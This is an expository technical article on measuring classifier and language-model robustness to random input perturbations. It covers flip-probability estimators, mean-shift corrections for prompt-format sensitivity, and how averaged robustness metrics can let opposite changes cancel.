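Curvature can also make the normal approximation inaccurate, even with Gaussian noise in every pixel. In the version of the running example with curvatures of +400 and −400, only two directions affect the margin. The change is ½(z₁² − z₂²), where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal values, and it has the same distribution as their product. Most such products are close to zero, but a few are very large. At a clean margin of 2, the normal formula gives a flip probability of 2.3%, close to the true 3.1%. At a clean margin of 5, it gives 3 in ten million, but the true probability is about 0.11%, almost 4,000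 times higher.

Two studies from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, found large errors of this kind when they extrapolated to rare events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often a chosen token would get the highest score in language models of one, two and four layers, drawing whole inputs at random instead of perturbing one input. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion draws per model and input distribution, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One method measured the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score on 65,536 draws, then extended a normal curve into the tail. Even with tuned parameters, it did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the token did much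 better.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) traced where such an error comes from. They estimated how often an output of an untrained network with random weights would exceed a threshold. Fitting a normal curve with the sampled mean and variance was more accurate than counting rare events, since the count is usually zero. It was less accurate than a method that also used the third cumulant, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. Replacing the sampled mean and variance with calculated ones made little difference. Most of the error came from treating the distribution as normal, so measuring μ and s more precisely would not have removed it.

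Neither study perturbed a single input to a trained classifier, so the errors may not be the same size in that setting. But the studies support using the normal formula for flip rates of a few per cent, and distrusting it when it gives a rate of one in a million.

### More than two classes

When there are several other classes, the predicted class has a separate lead over each of them, and the margin is the smallest of these leads. The label stays the same only if every lead stays positive. In a linear classifier under Gaussian noise, each lead is normally distributed, but the leads are correlated to some extent because the same noise affects them all.

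Suppose the predicted class leads each of two other classes by 2, and noise gives each lead a standard deviation of 1. Each of the other classes would outscore the predicted class in 2.3% of draws. If the two leads always move together, the probability that the label changes is also 2.3%. If they move independently, it is 4.5%, slightly less than twice 2.3% because both classes sometimes outscore the predicted class on the same draw. With nine equally close classes and independent leads, it is 18.7%.

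The formula that Han and colleagues derived handles any number of rivals. Let gᵢ be the lead over class i and uᵢ the weights of the predicted class minus those of class i. The lead has standard deviation σ‖uᵢ‖, so gᵢ/(σ‖uᵢ‖) is the number of standard deviations between it and zero. Then

probability of keeping the label = Φ_R(g₁/(σ‖u₁‖), g₂/(σ‖u₂‖), …)

with one entry per rival. Φ_R is the chance that a set of standard normal values with correlations R all fall below the listed numbers. Each correlation in R is the cosine of the angle between two of the vectors uᵢ. With one rival, the expression reduces to Φ(m/s), which is one minus the flip probability above when μ = 0.

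The two-class formula is not exact for the margin, because the smallest of several normal values is not normal. The average perturbed margin is also lower than the clean margin, even though no individual lead shifts on average. With two independent leads, the margin changes by −0.56 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.83. Putting these values into the two-class formula gives 4.1%, a little below the true 4.5%.

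In the trained networks that Han and colleagues examined, the leads were strongly correlated, so multiplying separate probabilities would have been inaccurate. Φ_R has no simple closed form in that case, so they evaluated it by sampling. The sampling needs only one dimension per rival, which is nine for the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, whereas each image has 3,072 pixel values.

They also tried a closed-form substitute, 1/(1 + e^−z₁ + e^−z₂ + …), where each z is one of the listed numbers. It tracked Φ_R closely on a CIFAR-10 network, but for the linear running example, with one rival and z = 2, it gives a flip probability of 11.9% instead of 2.3%.

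### Estimating the flip probability from slopes

For deep networks, Han and colleagues apply the formula to a linear approximation of each lead, and they offer two ways of choosing it.

The Taylor estimator uses the value and gradient of each lead at the clean input. With two classes, it estimates the flip probability as Φ(−m/(σ‖a‖)), where a is the gradient of the margin. The estimate leaves out the mean change and any variance due to curvature.

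The MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimator uses the straight-line fit that is closest to the network on average over the neighbourhood. The fit's constant is the average lead under noise, which is m + μ for two classes, and its slope is the average gradient under noise. Both averages come from running the network on a few noisy copies of the input.

The three versions of the running example show what each estimator can miss. The entries in the MMSE column hold if there are enough noisy copies for the averages to converge.

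| Margin near the clean input | True flip probability | Taylor | MMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Slope, with curvature −0.12 in every pixel | 30.9% | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| No slope, curvatures +400 and −400 | 3.1% | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the MMSE estimator detects the average loss of 1.5, but the Taylor estimator does not. In the third row, both fail because the gradient at the clean input is zero, and the average gradient is also zero, since steep slopes in opposite directions cancel. Averaging gradients can therefore hide sensitivity, just as averaging output changes can.

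Under Gaussian noise, the linear fit explains a part of the variance equal to σ² times the squared length of the average gradient. The full variance s² is at least this large, so the MMSE estimator can understate the spread but not overstate it, apart from sampling error.

Han and colleagues' error bounds for quadratic boundaries fit this pattern. The MMSE bound replaces the largest curvature in the Taylor bound with the largest minus the mean, so curvature that is equal in all directions adds no error when the input has very many dimensions. With more than two classes, the bounds multiply together one curvature term per rival class, so a single straight boundary would make the whole bound zero, however strongly the others curve. That cannot be right in general, so the bounds are best read as results for two classes.

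### Tests on image classifiers

Han and colleagues tested the estimators on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (FashionMNIST), and on photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The models ranged from linear classifiers to convolutional networks and vision transformers. As a reference, they classified 10,000 noisy copies of each image and counted how often the label stayed the same.

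The MMSE estimator came closest to the reference, and the Taylor estimator was nearly as close. On linear models, both were accurate at every noise level. They also stayed accurate under stronger noise in networks trained with a penalty on steep gradients, which makes a network closer to linear around each image. However, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94% to 85%.

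The estimators need much less computation than direct counting. For 50 CIFAR-10 images on a graphics processor, direct counting took about 20 minutes, the MMSE estimator 6 seconds and the Taylor estimator 2 seconds. Much of that gap came from processing noisy copies one at a time. With batching, counting took 35 seconds and the MMSE estimator took 2. The MMSE timings used five noisy copies per image, which Han and colleagues judged sufficient. The accuracy comparison used 500.

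Estimating the flip probability from the model's confidence, the softmax probability of the winning class, takes less computation but did worst in the comparison. Confidence depends only on the clean scores, so it does not change with the noise level or the slope. In the linear running example, doubling all the weights while holding the clean margin at 2 leaves the confidence at 0.881 but raises the flip probability from 2.3% to 15.9%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, confidence and stability under noise were not strongly correlated in an ordinary network. The correlation rose with the gradient penalty but stayed modest.

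Han and colleagues also tested whether stable and unstable images look different. For each CIFAR-10 class, they took the 25 images with the highest MMSE estimates and the 25 with the lowest, and trained a small network to tell the two groups apart. It classified 92% of held-out images correctly. When they sorted the images by confidence instead, the same kind of network classified 58% correctly, which is within the range of random guessing because only 50 images were held out. On CIFAR-100, with 500 held-out images, the accuracies were 74% and 55%. This is evidence that stability under noise is related to visible features of an image. The correlations are more direct evidence against using confidence as a substitute for measuring stability.

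Unstable images tended to have muted colours and an object that blended into its background, while stable ones were bright with strong contrast. Stability also differed between classes: the CIFAR-10 network was more stable on frogs than on aeroplanes, and the FashionMNIST network was more stable on sandals than on pullovers. An average over the whole test set would hide these differences. Han and colleagues expected stability to go with accuracy but did not find this, so a class's accuracy is no guide to its flip rate. We also can't tell from the flip rate alone whether a class is unstable because its margins are small or because noise changes them a lot.

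### Work since 2024

More recent comparisons often use a slightly different probability, that a prediction stays correct under random perturbation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured it in *PRBench* across 229 models and seven image datasets. An image that a model misclassifies with and without noise counts as a failure on this measure, even though its flip probability may be zero. Training on worst-case perturbations usually raised the measure more than training methods designed for random ones, but those methods usually preserved more accuracy on clean images.

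Direct sampling also remains in use. Randomized smoothing gives each input the label it receives most often under random noise, so it relies on the probability of each class under that noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains how this probability leads to a formal guarantee about nearby inputs. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) fits the noise to the local structure of the data and estimates the class probabilities from random draws because they are intractable to calculate. A linear approximation would be faster, but its error on a given deep network is usually unknown, while sampling error has known statistical limits.

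## When does a shift in the mean matter, and what does removing it achieve?

A mean change far from zero can alone break a classifier. In the earlier example with a clean margin of 1, a mean change of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, almost every perturbation flips the label. Averaging the model's output over many perturbed copies of the input, a common way to steady predictions, removes the spread but leaves an average perturbed margin of −0.5, so the label flips every time.

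Zhou and colleagues argue that language models often fail in this way, and that a systematic shift in the average internal output is a major cause of fragility under harmless edits to a prompt. They support this with a mathematical guarantee, which they call a certificate, and with experiments in which they try to remove the shift.

### A certificate built from the mean and the variance

The certificate is the bound C + √(VN/φ) from the previous section, for N inputs with mean changes of at most C and variances of at most V.

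For a single input, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance that Δ lies t or more from its mean to V/t². The size of a change is at most its distance from the mean plus the size of the mean:

|Δ| ≤ |Δ − μ| + |μ|

The change therefore exceeds C + t with probability at most V/t². For N inputs, the probability that at least one change exceeds C + t is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, NV/t². Setting this sum equal to the accepted failure probability φ gives t = √(VN/φ), so the bound is C + √(VN/φ).

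With φ = 0.05, the limits are:

| Largest mean change C | Largest variance V | Limit for 1 input | Limit for 70 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.47 | 37.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1.95 | 5.2 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 3.7 |

The top row has a mean change of zero but the weakest guarantee, which allows a change of 4.47 for a single input, more than twice the clean margin in the running example. In the middle row, the mean accounts for most of the single-input limit, so eliminating the variance would lower that limit only from 1.95 to 1.5. This is the situation Zhou and colleagues have in mind when they call it infeasible to achieve robustness through variance alone.

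If a single input can tolerate changes of at most 1, no guarantee is possible when C is 1.5, whatever the variance, or when V is 1, whatever the mean. The number of inputs also matters, because it multiplies the variance but not the mean. With the 70 questions per task that Zhou and colleagues test, removing a mean shift of 1.5 lowers the limit in the table only from 5.2 to 3.7.

A second version of the certificate replaces the variance with a limit on steepness. If the noise in each of n coordinates lies between −c and c, and the output changes by at most γ per unit of distance in the input, the bound is C + cγ√(2n ln(2N/φ)). It grows very slowly with the number of inputs, N, but it can be extremely loose. For the linear running example with noise of ±0.05 in each pixel, the bound for one input is 272, while the standard deviation of the change is 1. The bound is loose because the proof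 limits each pixel's effect using only the slope in the steepest direction. Using each pixel's own weight of 0.2 instead would give 2.7.

Both versions limit the size of the change and ignore its sign, so an increase in the mean margin weakens the guarantee as much as a decrease of the same size. But the harm a shift does depends on where it moves the input relative to the decision boundary.

### Four ways a shift can affect two classes

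Zhou and colleagues distinguish four cases for a two-class task in which the model computes a single decision value, positive for class 1 and negative for class 2. For example, one input from each class might have clean decision values of +2 and −2, and perturbation might shift each input's average decision value by 1.5. The simplest correction subtracts the same constant from every decision value.

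| Direction of the shifts | Average values after perturbation | Smaller distance from zero | Same, after the best constant correction | Mean change in decision value | Mean change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both towards zero | +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Both upwards | +3.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Both downwards | +0.5 and −3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Both away from zero | +3.5 and −3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | +1.5 |

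When both values move towards zero, adding a constant that helps one class hurts the other. When both move up or both move down, subtracting the common shift restores their original distances from zero. When both move away from zero, the perturbation has made the predictions more secure, so no correction is needed.

Both columns of mean changes average over the two inputs, so each can be zero even when an input has moved closer to the boundary. In the top row, the mean change in the decision value is zero although both inputs have lost three quarters of their distance from the boundary. In the two middle rows, the mean change in the margin is zero although one input has lost that much. These middle rows are also the only ones where correcting the output by a constant can repair the loss. A tester who sees a mean margin change of zero over a balanced test set could therefore miss a harmful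 shift that is easy to correct.

Zhou and colleagues report all four cases in tests of Llama-3.1-8B with changed prompt formats. On one task, perturbation lowered accuracy by 20.9 percentage points and a correction regained 16.9 of them. On another, accuracy fell by 2.5 points and the correction lowered it by a further 3.7. On a third, perturbation raised accuracy by 4.2 points and the correction removed 1.2 points of that gain. These outcomes match the diagrams, but accuracy alone isn't enough to confirm the explanation, because a wider spread around an unchanged mean can also lower accuracy.

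### Correcting with a constant

For several inputs, C is smallest when the constant subtracted is midway between the highest and lowest mean changes. If these are −0.5 and −1.5, subtracting −1 reduces C from 1.5 to 0.5. If they are +1 and −1, as in Model 1 in the first section, the best constant is zero, so the correction leaves C unchanged.

Applying the same constant correction to all prompts loses some security on clean ones, which had no shift to correct. In the row where both values move upwards, subtracting 1.5 restores the perturbed averages to +2 and −2 but changes the clean values to +0.5 and −3.5.

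Zhou and colleagues tested constants on two-class tasks, looking for values that improved both the certificate and the accuracy on perturbed training prompts. They found such values for 7 of 23 combinations of model, task and type of edit. On unseen prompts, the constants raised accuracy under perturbation in six of the seven but lowered clean accuracy in four. The largest gain was 12.8 points, and in that case clean accuracy fell by 8.3 points.

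This is the closest the study comes to testing the mean alone, because a constant can't reduce variance. But the search used the correct answers, so it could also have corrected a preference for one class that existed before any perturbation.

### Correcting each prompt separately

The more flexible method predicts a separate shift for each prompt. Zhou and colleagues fit a linear regression on perturbed training prompts, using the model's final internal features to predict how far each class's score has moved from its clean value, and then subtract the prediction. The fit requires clean versions of the training prompts but not the correct answers. Since the model's last layer is also linear, they can merge the correction into its weights, so the corrected model takes almost no extra time to run.

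They tested this on classification tasks and multiple-choice questions, using the base versions of three openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen-3-8B. For each task, they sampled 200 examples and 200 perturbations per example. Format edits changed elements such as separators and option labels, while text edits added typos, invisible characters and markup. They used half of the examples for fitting, 35% for testing and 15% for a separate check. The formats used in testing did not appear in the fitting data.

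Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. The table averages results over tasks. "Certified" is the share of test examples for which a Chebyshev certificate guarantees a correct answer on at least 90% of perturbations.

| Edits and model | Tasks | Points lost to perturbation | Points regained | Change on clean prompts | Certified before | Certified after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
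| Format, Llama | 6 | 22.9 | 13.9 | −4.4 | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| Format, Olmo | 8 | 15.4 | 10.6 | −3.3 | 8.9% | 36.4% |
| Format, Qwen | 5 | 17.0 | 16.1 | −2.7 | 9.4% | 55.7% |
| Text, Llama | 6 | 17.7 | 11.1 | −13.4 | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Text, Olmo | 7 | 23.0 | 11.2 | −11.4 | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Text, Qwen | 3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | −1.0 | 32.4% | 63.8% |

Accuracy on perturbed prompts rose in 33 of the 35 combinations, and clean accuracy fell in 26. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often users send perturbed prompts. For Qwen with format edits, the gains outweigh the losses once about 14% of prompts are perturbed. For Llama with text edits, the threshold is about 55%. The small clean losses are uncertain because each task has 70 test questions, so 2.7 points is about two questions.

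Zhou and colleagues also tried adding a term to the regression that controls how strongly the correction acts on clean prompts. On one Qwen task, the best setting eliminated the loss of clean accuracy and raised the certified share from 41.4% to 61.4%. On another, clean accuracy fell by 33 points at one setting and rose by 10 at the next. These results come from the 15% of examples held out for the separate check, only 30 questions per task, so the differences between settings may be due to chance.

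### What the certified shares mean

The certificates for individual examples use the margin of the correct class and account for the sign of the shift. They require the average perturbed margin to be far enough above zero to leave room for the spread. If we apply Chebyshev's inequality directly and allow a 10% chance of failure, the average must be at least √10, or about 3.2, standard deviations above zero. In the linear running example it is only two standard deviations above zero, so the example would not be certified even though only 2.3% of perturbations flip its label.

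Many uncertified examples are stable in practice. When Qwen answered multiple-choice questions from two given facts, the correction restored all the accuracy lost to format edits. It certified only 2.9% of the examples, but accuracy on perturbed versions of the rest was 97.8%. The certificates were reliable where they applied, with accuracy of at least 91.9% on perturbed versions of certified examples in every task.

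The gap is wider for guarantees about new questions. For Qwen with format edits, the correction raised the guaranteed accuracy under perturbation from 2.0% to 37.9%, averaged over tasks, while the measured accuracy after correction was about 94%. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range of the changes instead of their variance, certified fewer individual examples, with none before the correction and 27.4% after it.

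Even by the Chebyshev measure, 44% of Qwen's examples and 83% of Llama's remained uncertified under format edits after the correction. The certified share is useful for comparing a model before and after a change, but it greatly understates how often the answers are right.

### How much of the gain comes from the mean?

The regression is fitted to individual output changes, not to their average for each prompt. Its correction can therefore vary between perturbed versions of the same prompt, so it can reduce the variance as well as the mean shift.

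In the five-change case from the first section, the mean of the changes (+3, −3, +1, −1 and 0) is already zero, so subtracting it would not prevent the one flip. Suppose a regression can predict two thirds of each change from the perturbed input. Subtracting its predictions leaves changes of +1, −1, +⅓, −⅓ and 0. The mean is still zero, but the variance falls from 4 to 0.44 and the flip disappears.

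Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of correction can compensate for both C and V. Their main measure of improvement is the percentage reduction in the limit C + √(VN/φ). This reduction averaged 76.5% for Qwen with format edits. Because the limit combines C and V, this percentage does not show how much of the reduction came from each.

On a task of completing a story from its beginning and end, a constant correction regained 12.8 of the 19.3 points that Llama had lost to format edits, almost as much as the regression's 14.4. On a story-title task, a constant correction lowered Qwen's perturbed accuracy by 1.1 points, while the regression raised it by 6.0. Removing a common shift seems to account for much of the benefit on some tasks and none of it on others. A cleaner experiment would subtract only each input's own mean change, leave its variance alone, and compare the result with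 the full regression.

### The choice of tasks

Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which the model had at least 70% accuracy on clean prompts and lost more than 1% under perturbation. This is sensible for studying a repair, which requires some damage, but it means the results can't show how often language models have a mean change near zero, or how often perturbation does any harm.

They also report results for Llama on a wider set of 24 tasks with format edits. Perturbation raised accuracy on eight of them, and the median change was a loss of about 2.6 points. On the six tasks that passed the filter, the average loss was 22.9 points. The correction raised perturbed accuracy on 15 of the 24 tasks and lowered it on nine. Averaged over all 24, it raised accuracy by 2.4 points on perturbed prompts and lowered it by 2.7 on clean ones. The correction is better suited to a task with a known,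 sizeable loss than to routine use on every task.

Zhou and colleagues found mean shifts in many of Llama's 4,096 final features. These shifts also come from outside the filtered set, on a task where format edits raised accuracy by 5.1 points. A large mean shift inside a model need not harm its answers, because it may act on features that hardly affect the choice between classes, or it may move the scores further from the decision boundary.

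In preliminary experiments on longer answers, Zhou and colleagues corrected Qwen's features at an intermediate layer, along the single direction in which the shifts varied most. On four question-answering and summarisation tasks with text edits, correcting the earliest layer regained between 63% and 123% of the lost performance. Correcting layer 32 made performance worse on every task. By that depth, an edit's effects may have spread through the features in ways that a correction along one direction cannot undo.

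### Evidence from other corrections

Zhou and colleagues describe their method as close in spirit to batch calibration, which Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Batch Calibration* to offset biases introduced by a prompt. For each class, batch calibration averages the log-probability over a batch of inputs and subtracts that average from every prediction. The correction is a constant for each class, but the user can re-estimate it for each prompt format.

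Whether the mean is taken over formats or over questions matters when formats shift the output in opposite directions. Suppose one format adds 1 to the lead of "yes" over "no" on every question and another subtracts 1. Each question's mean change over the two formats is zero, so subtracting a single mean shift from both formats corrects nothing. Batch calibration, applied to each format separately, removes both shifts by correcting the mean over questions. This reduces the variance of each question's output across formats.

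*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared batch calibration with other methods on 52 tasks and eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters. Batch calibration raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the gap between the best and worst of ten formats on six of them. This suggests that part of the sensitivity to format is a shift shared by many questions.

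Batch calibration subtracts a class's high average even when that average is partly justified, as it is when 90% of the correct answers belong to that class. Seleznyov and colleagues tested this by making the classes that unequal. Batch calibration's average rank among five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, where 1 is best, and no other method's rank worsened. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem in their regression by comparing each perturbed prompt with its own clean version.

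Two of the other methods show that either average accuracy or stability can improve without the other. Fine-tuning on varied formats raised average accuracy the most, but it reduced the gap between formats on only one of the eight models. Averaging the predicted probabilities over several formats reduced the gap on four models but lowered accuracy, because a single poor format could distort the average.

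Larger models may have less to correct. On ten of the tasks, the gap between the best and worst formats averaged 16 to 19 percentage points for two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, leading models at the time, it averaged 3 to 5 points but reached 8 to 10 on individual tasks.

Earlier work on images found that correcting shifted internal statistics could recover accuracy. Many image classifiers rescale their internal features using a mean and variance stored during training. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced these with values calculated from the corrupted images. This raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, on corrupted photographs from 39.2% to 50.7%. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption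 Robustness*, reached 48.7% with statistics from only 32 images.

Both studies corrected the mean and the variance together, so neither isolates the effect of the mean. The variance they corrected measures how features vary across images, whereas s² measures how the output for one image varies across perturbations. Schneider and colleagues found that the correction did not help networks first trained on 3.5 billion images, and slightly increased the error of the largest one.

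A consistent shift in a model's internal features can also be a poor predictor of which answers will be wrong. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, studied typing errors in the letters that make up Korean syllables. In the four models they examined, these errors moved the internal features in a common direction whether or not the model then answered correctly. A simple detector trained on those features could recognise kinds of error absent from its training data.

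The errors that were easier to detect did not always do more harm. In Qwen3-4B, deleting the final consonant of syllables lowered accuracy by an average of 4.2 points, while repeating a letter lowered it by 1.3. Yet the detector ranked a prompt with repeated letters above a clean one 94% of the time, compared with 84% for deleted consonants.

Lee and Lee used the detector to send suspect prompts to a slower mode in which the model reasons step by step before answering. On prompts with transposed letters inside syllables, this raised EXAONE-3.5-7.8B's accuracy from 41.4% to 44.7%, compared with 47.2% on clean prompts. The method recovered more than half of the lost accuracy without correcting the shift in the features.

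## Which robustness measures let changes cancel, and which do not?

A robustness measure reduces many output changes to one number, usually by averaging them and removing their signs with an absolute value or a square. Opposite changes cancel if the measure averages before it removes the signs, but not if it removes the signs first. Published measures do these steps in different orders. Some also average over several things, such as inputs, perturbations and classes, so changes may cancel in one average but not in another.

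### Averaging effects with and without their signs

The problem first came up in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a computer model's inputs affect its output. In *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991), Morris proposed a method for finding the inputs that matter in a model too complicated to analyze mathematically. The analyst picks a random starting point, changes one input by a fixed step, and divides the change in output by the step. The result is the input's elementary effect at that point. The analyst repeats this from other starting points, and Morris reports the mean and standard deviation of each input's effects.

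Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, point out that the mean effect can miss an important input. If raising an input increases the output from some starting points and decreases it from others, the effects partly cancel. They therefore added μ*, the mean of the effects' absolute values.

For example, take three inputs with three effects each:

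| Input | Effects | Mean | Standard deviation | μ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2, +2, +2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | +3, −2, −1 | 0 | 2.16 | 2 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who looked only at the mean would discard both B and C, although B's effects are as large as A's on average. To an analyst who looked only at the standard deviation, A would seem as inert as C. μ* distinguishes A and B from the inactive C, but it has the same value for A and B.

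Campolongo and colleagues recommend reading μ* together with the mean, which requires no extra model runs. If both are large, the effects have the same sign. If μ* is large and the mean is small, the signs are mixed. Morris's original pair contains similar information, since it can be used to calculate the mean squared effect, which is 4.67 for B. Campolongo and colleagues preferred absolute values to squares because extreme values distort them less.

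Morris's standard deviation shows whether an input's effect depends on the starting point, which happens when the model is curved or its inputs interact. It differs from s, the spread of the output change under noise. In the linear running example, each pixel has an elementary effect of +0.2 or −0.2 that is the same from every starting point, so Morris's standard deviation is zero for all 10,000 pixels. Noise still moves the margin with a standard deviation of 1.

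The group version of μ* is closer to a noise test. It changes several inputs at once, some up and some down, and averages the absolute change in output. If all the pixels in the running example form one group and each moves by +0.05 or −0.05 at random, the mean absolute change is about 0.8. Grouping also saves computation. The ungrouped method changes one input at a time, so a series covering k inputs takes k + 1 runs. Ten series would take 210 runs for a model with 20 inputs, but 100,010 for the running example.

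Removing the sign also discards useful information, because the size of an effect does not show whether it raised or lowered the target answer's score. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) raises this issue for language models. The study had set a criterion that required a positive mean on maths and health data, and the data did not meet it. When the mean is near zero and the signs are mixed, the sign of each change may still be predictable, but the paper rightly requires separate evidence for this.

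### Averaging over sentences or over names

A model that scores comments for toxicity should give "I hate" followed by a singer's name a similar score whichever singer is named. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) found that one such model's scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.90 for four singers, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested this model and a sentiment model on four sets of 1,000 online comments, replacing a pronoun such as "he" or "she" in each comment with the names of controversial public figures.

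They defined three measures of the change in score. Here x is a comment, xₙ is the same comment with name n, and f(x) is the model's score for x.

- ScoreSens is the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over comments. It keeps the sign and gives one value per name.
- ScoreDev is the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across names, calculated for each comment and then averaged over comments.
- ScoreRange is the highest f(xₙ) minus the lowest, also averaged over comments.

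On the Reddit comments, the toxicity model's ScoreSens ran from almost −0.02 for some names to just over +0.03 for others. ScoreRange was 0.107, about twice the gap between the highest and lowest ScoreSens, so a tester who saw only the small ScoreSens values could wrongly conclude that names hardly matter.

The two figures would match if one name always produced the highest score and another always the lowest. They do not match, so a name's effect must vary between comments, and ScoreSens averages out that variation.

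Prabhakaran and colleagues also used the other measures to compare the two models. ScoreRange was 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment, so they called the sentiment model much more sensitive. However, sentiment scores run from −1 to +1, a scale twice as wide as the toxicity scale. The sentiment model's range was about 3.5 times the toxicity model's in raw scores, but only about 1.7 times relative to the scale.

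ScoreDev and ScoreRange can also miss changes, because they compare the scores for different names with each other and not with the score for the original pronoun. If every name raised every score by 0.2, both would be zero, and only ScoreSens would show the shift.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) includes the original in its standard deviation, so a shift shared by all perturbed versions affects the result. The effect shrinks as the number of perturbed versions grows. A shared shift of 0.2 gives a standard deviation of 0.08 with four perturbed versions but only 0.02 with 99, because the original is then just one of 100 values.

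The same paper uses a signed measure, the performance drop rate, which averages 1 − (original score/perturbed score), so opposite changes can cancel. If the original scores 0.5 and two perturbed versions score 1 and ⅓, the terms are +0.5 and −0.5, and the drop rate is zero.

### Counting label changes

A score can move a long way without changing the label, so Prabhakaran and colleagues added a fourth measure, LabelDist. For each name, it compares the set of comments labelled toxic before the swap with the set labelled toxic afterwards:

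LabelDist = 1 − (number in both sets)/(number in at least one set)

LabelDist measures how much the set of comments labeled toxic changes when a name is swapped, averaged over names. Suppose the model labels 100 of 1,000 comments toxic, and a swap removes ten of them and adds ten others. The total is still 100, so the net change is zero. But 90 comments are in both sets and 110 are in at least one, so this swap contributes a distance of 1 − 90/110, or about 0.18, to the average.

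In the experiments, LabelDist for the toxicity model ranged from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the score required to label a comment toxic. The set of comments labeled toxic therefore changed substantially even though the average shifts in score were small.

LabelDist differs from a flip probability because it leaves out comments that are non-toxic both before and after the perturbation. In the example with 1,000 comments, only 2% change their label. When few comments are toxic, a few flips can produce a high value, which may partly explain why LabelDist stayed high at strict thresholds even though names moved the scores of highly toxic comments less.

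A signed average of label changes is easy to mistake for a flip rate. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, tested a classifier that detects smiles. They generated artificial faces and changed one attribute at a time, such as makeup or apparent age. With the label y coded as 1 for "smiling" and 0 for "not smiling", their classification sensitivity is the average of

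y(changed face) − y(original face)

This average is the share of faces that flip to "smiling" minus the share that flip away from it, although they describe it as the likelihood that a classification flips in either direction. If a change of makeup flips 100 of 500 smiling faces to "not smiling" and 100 of 500 unsmiling faces to "smiling", the average is zero even though 20% of the labels have changed.

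Denton and colleagues also calculate the measure separately for each starting label. Within each group, labels can change in only one direction, so flips cannot cancel. In the example, the two averages are −0.2 and +0.2. Weighting their absolute values by group size gives the overall flip rate of 20%. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that the combined measure shows the direction of the effect but not the number of flips.

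Splitting faces by starting label does not stop score changes from cancelling, because the scores of faces that start as "smiling" can still rise or fall. When the changes cancel, the average score change is close to zero even if the classifier responds to the difference between the two versions of a face. Denton and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that the average will be close to zero only if the classifier is blind to that difference. A footnote in their paper gives the average absolute change, which would support the statement, but they considered it less relevant to systematic bias.

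Another way to prevent cancellation is to count flips in one direction only. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) tested language models on 677 pairs of school maths problems that differed in characters' names or in how numbers were written. It counted a flip when the model solved the original but not the altered version. It ignored wrong answers that became right, so these could not offset the flips. But a model that failed every original problem would have no flips, however much its answers varied.

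The flip probability counts every change of decision. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, uses one minus this probability, averaged over small input perturbations, and calls it R_class, so robust models score close to one.

### Taking the absolute value or variance after averaging

Opposite changes can still cancel in a measure whose formula contains an absolute value or a square. In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) study detectors that estimate the probability that an image is AI-generated. For each image, they subtract the detector's score for the original from its score after a transformation such as JPEG compression. They average these differences separately for real and fake images to get the mean score shift. A positive shift means that, on average, the transformation raises the estimated probability that an image is AI-generated.

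Their summary measure, aggregated transformation sensitivity (ATS), adds the two mean shifts at each level of the transformation, takes the absolute value of the sum, and averages over levels:

ATS = average over levels of |mean shift for real images + mean shift for fake images|

Shifts in opposite directions at different compression levels cannot cancel, because the measure takes the absolute value of each level's shift before averaging across levels. Within a level, changes can cancel first between images of the same class and then between real and fake images.

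Ricker and colleagues deliberately let shifts in the two classes cancel. They distinguish bias, where a transformation pushes both classes towards the same answer, from a lack of robustness, where it makes both harder to recognise. If compression moves the scores of real images from 0.1 to 0.4 and those of fake images from 0.9 to 0.6, the shifts sum to zero, and the detector has become less certain but favours neither class.

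The sum is also zero if real images move from 0.3 to 0.6 and fake ones from 0.7 to 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector now gets every image wrong, so ATS can be near zero even when accuracy is completely lost.

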